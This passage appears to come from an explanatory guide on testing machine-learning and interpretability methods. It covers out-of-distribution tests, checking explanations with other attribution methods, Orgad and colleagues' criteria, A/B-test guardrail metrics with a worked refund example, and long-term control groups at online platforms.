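An ordinary test set would not have shown the benefit of highlighting. When Joshi and colleagues used highlights for all the training data, one version of the method barely changed accuracy on familiar film reviews, from 94.2% to 94.1%, but raised it on restaurant reviews from 92.1% to 94.6%.

A test that deliberately differs from the training data becomes less useful once developers know how it differs. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) showed this in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* using VQA-CP, a set of questions about pictures where answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test. They guessed at random, favouring answers that were rare in training, and got 83% of the yes-or-no questions right without using the pictures, which was better than any published method they compared.

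They also found that most researchers used the test questions to choose their models' settings, then retrained the models on a different dataset to check ordinary performance. They recommend testing the same trained model on both shifted and ordinary questions, and tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method. Testing on several kinds of shift is better than testing on one, because a trick that works for one may fail on the others.

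### Checking with a different explanation method

A model trained to improve one kind of explanation will usually score well on that kind. In the digit experiment, the input-gradient penalty reduced the score for attribution on the planted square from 23.1% to 0.0%, measured by input gradients. The score stayed above zero under two methods not used in training, falling from 38.7% to 13.3% with GradCAM and from 59.8% to 32.1% with LIME.

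Test accuracy returned to its level on digits without squares, so the repair had largely worked. The attribution remaining on the square could mean that the model still used it slightly or that GradCAM and LIME were inaccurate. A team can find out by moving the square and checking whether the predictions change. New maps can also reveal another fault. After researchers penalised the use of coloured patches in skin images, the maps showed the model relying on the images' dark corners. Goodfire proposes reserving some interpretability tools for testing for the same reason.

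### The criteria of Orgad and colleagues

Orgad and colleagues criticise researchers for "grading on a curve", by which they mean comparing interpretability methods only with each other. They propose four criteria for work that changes a model:

- *Comparison with standard methods.* The change should outperform prompting and fine-tuning on ordinary measures such as accuracy. Many interpretability methods would fail this test, as AxBench showed for steering.
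- *Mechanistic faithfulness.* Changing the part that the explanation identifies should have the predicted effect. If researchers think they have found where a model compares items while sorting a list, they should be able to make it swap two particular items.
- *Generalisation.* The finding should hold for other inputs, training runs, model designs and sizes, without researchers having to rediscover it each time.
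- *Specificity.* The part should explain the behaviour better than other candidates do, and changing it should leave unrelated abilities intact. Changing a neuron for the sentiment of a review should alter the tone but not the facts.

For explanations that people use in their work, the criteria are whether people perform better and understand the explanations, and whether the explanations stay stable when the input changes slightly. For policy, the criterion is whether a method makes audits and monitoring more feasible.

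Orgad and colleagues also answer objections. Some researchers defend curiosity-driven work because nobody knows which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that such work is valuable, but think the field will have more impact if it keeps track of practical uses. Others think safety is the only proper goal and worry that better performance also has harmful uses. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader standard that includes both safety and performance.

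The third objection is that interpretability may never outperform simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence, but reply that the field is young and already has some successes. This is a good argument for more research, but a team choosing a method for a product still needs to know how interpretability compares with simpler methods.

### A sales gain that loses money

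Unlike these tests, an A/B test can show how customers will respond, if its groups differ only in what the team is testing. For example, a team testing the effect of the reasons in a sales alert needs to send alerts to both groups, but LinkedIn's control accounts received none.

The test also needs the right metric. Suppose an online shop trains a model to write more persuasive product descriptions, then shows the old and new versions to 100,000 customers each. With the new version, the share of customers who buy rises from 5.0% to 5.4%, and the share who get a refund rises from 0.6% to 1.1%.

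| | Old descriptions | New descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 5,000 | 5,400 |
| Margin, at $40 per sale | $200,000 | $216,000 |
| Refunds | 600 | 1,100 |
| Cost, at $70 per refund | $42,000 | $77,000 |
| Net value | $158,000 | $139,000 |

Sales rise by 8%, which is far too much to be chance in groups of this size, but net value falls by 12%.

A guardrail metric is a number that must not get worse by more than a set amount while the team tries to improve another. Here the 400 extra sales bring in $16,000, enough to pay for 228 extra refunds, so the shop could set a limit of 0.2 percentage points on the rise in refunds. Refunds actually rose by 0.5 points, which is over the limit.

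*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes how Spotify uses guardrail metrics. A test has to show that any harm to these metrics is smaller than a set limit, so a small test that merely fails to detect harm does not pass. Spotify also checks whether any success or guardrail metric has worsened, and uses separate quality metrics to check that the experiment is valid.

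A change that breaks a guardrail can still go ahead. According to InfoQ (2021), Airbnb's system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and the company stopped about five of them after review. In *AgentX* (2026), an AI agent judges A/B tests of a recommender system and refers broken guardrails to people, who can approve the change if the gain is large enough. It is easiest to judge whether the gain outweighs the harm when both are measured in dollars, as they are for the shop.

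Guardrails can also miss harm that appears after a test ends. If only a fifth of the refunds come in before the shop's test ends, the shop will count 120 for the old descriptions and 220 for the new ones. The rise is then only 0.1 points, within the limit, and the new descriptions appear to earn $9,000 more.

### Short tests and long-term control groups

A company can catch late effects by keeping a random group of users on the old version for months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments last three days to three months, while the platforms care most about results over a quarter or a year.

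In one experiment, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the signals that lower the ranking of poor content such as clickbait. After one month, these users were more active than other users by most measures, and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. A one-month test would have favoured removing the signals, but after two years these users were less active than the others.

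YouTube saw the reverse when it ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the control group.

The experts thought such reversals were rare and occurred mainly with changes involving content quality, aggressive charging in games, and prices. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But two months may be too short to reveal an effect like Facebook's. Companies also tend to stop experiments that start very badly, so they have less long-term evidence about harmful changes. More often, an effect keeps its direction but changes in size. When Pinterest added notification badges, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%.

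Since companies cannot run every test for a year, they rely on short-term proxies. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company needs at least some long experiments to validate a proxy. Suppose past experiments that raised activity after 7 days also raised it after 60. A team could still raise 7-day activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without making the product more worth returning to. A proxy that worked for notifications may also fail for changes to ranking.

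Chance can make a proxy look like a better predictor than it is. If one group happens to contain more active people, both its 7-day and its 60-day figures will be higher, even if the change had no effect. Analysts can avoid this by splitting each experiment's users at random, then comparing the 7-day effect in one half with the 60-day effect in the other.

*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) recommends keeping a control group that receives none of the changes a company has launched because they improved a proxy metric. If the proxy showed a gain for each change but the long-term outcome is no better with the changes than in the control group, the proxy has failed. The company behind the paper also recalculates its proxy every five to six months.

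People may return to a product for years without benefiting from it, so even a perfect long-term test of activity can't show whether the product serves their interests. A company that cares about those interests has to measure them separately.

### Costs and blind spots

Comparing a change with a simple prompt and running existing benchmarks usually take the fewest resources, so these tests make sense for almost any change to a language model. Long-term control groups are worth running mainly for changes to content quality, prices or engagement, where short tests are most likely to give misleading results.

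| Test | Cost | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random explanation | Another training run, or about 12 hours on one GPU for a sparse autoencoder | The real explanation beats a random one but not a simple prompt |
| Same effort without explanations | A second set of labels and a record of the time spent | The result reverses with a larger or smaller budget |
| Distribution shift | Collecting and labelling data from new conditions | The model fails under a shift that nobody tested |
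| Unrelated abilities | Computing time for existing benchmarks | The model loses an ability that no benchmark covers |
| Different explanation method | Computing time and people to inspect the results | Both methods have the same weakness |
| Guardrail metrics | More users or a longer test | The harm is unmeasured or appears after the test |
| Long-term control group | Maintaining an old version and withholding improvements from some users | One harmful change is hidden among many good ones |
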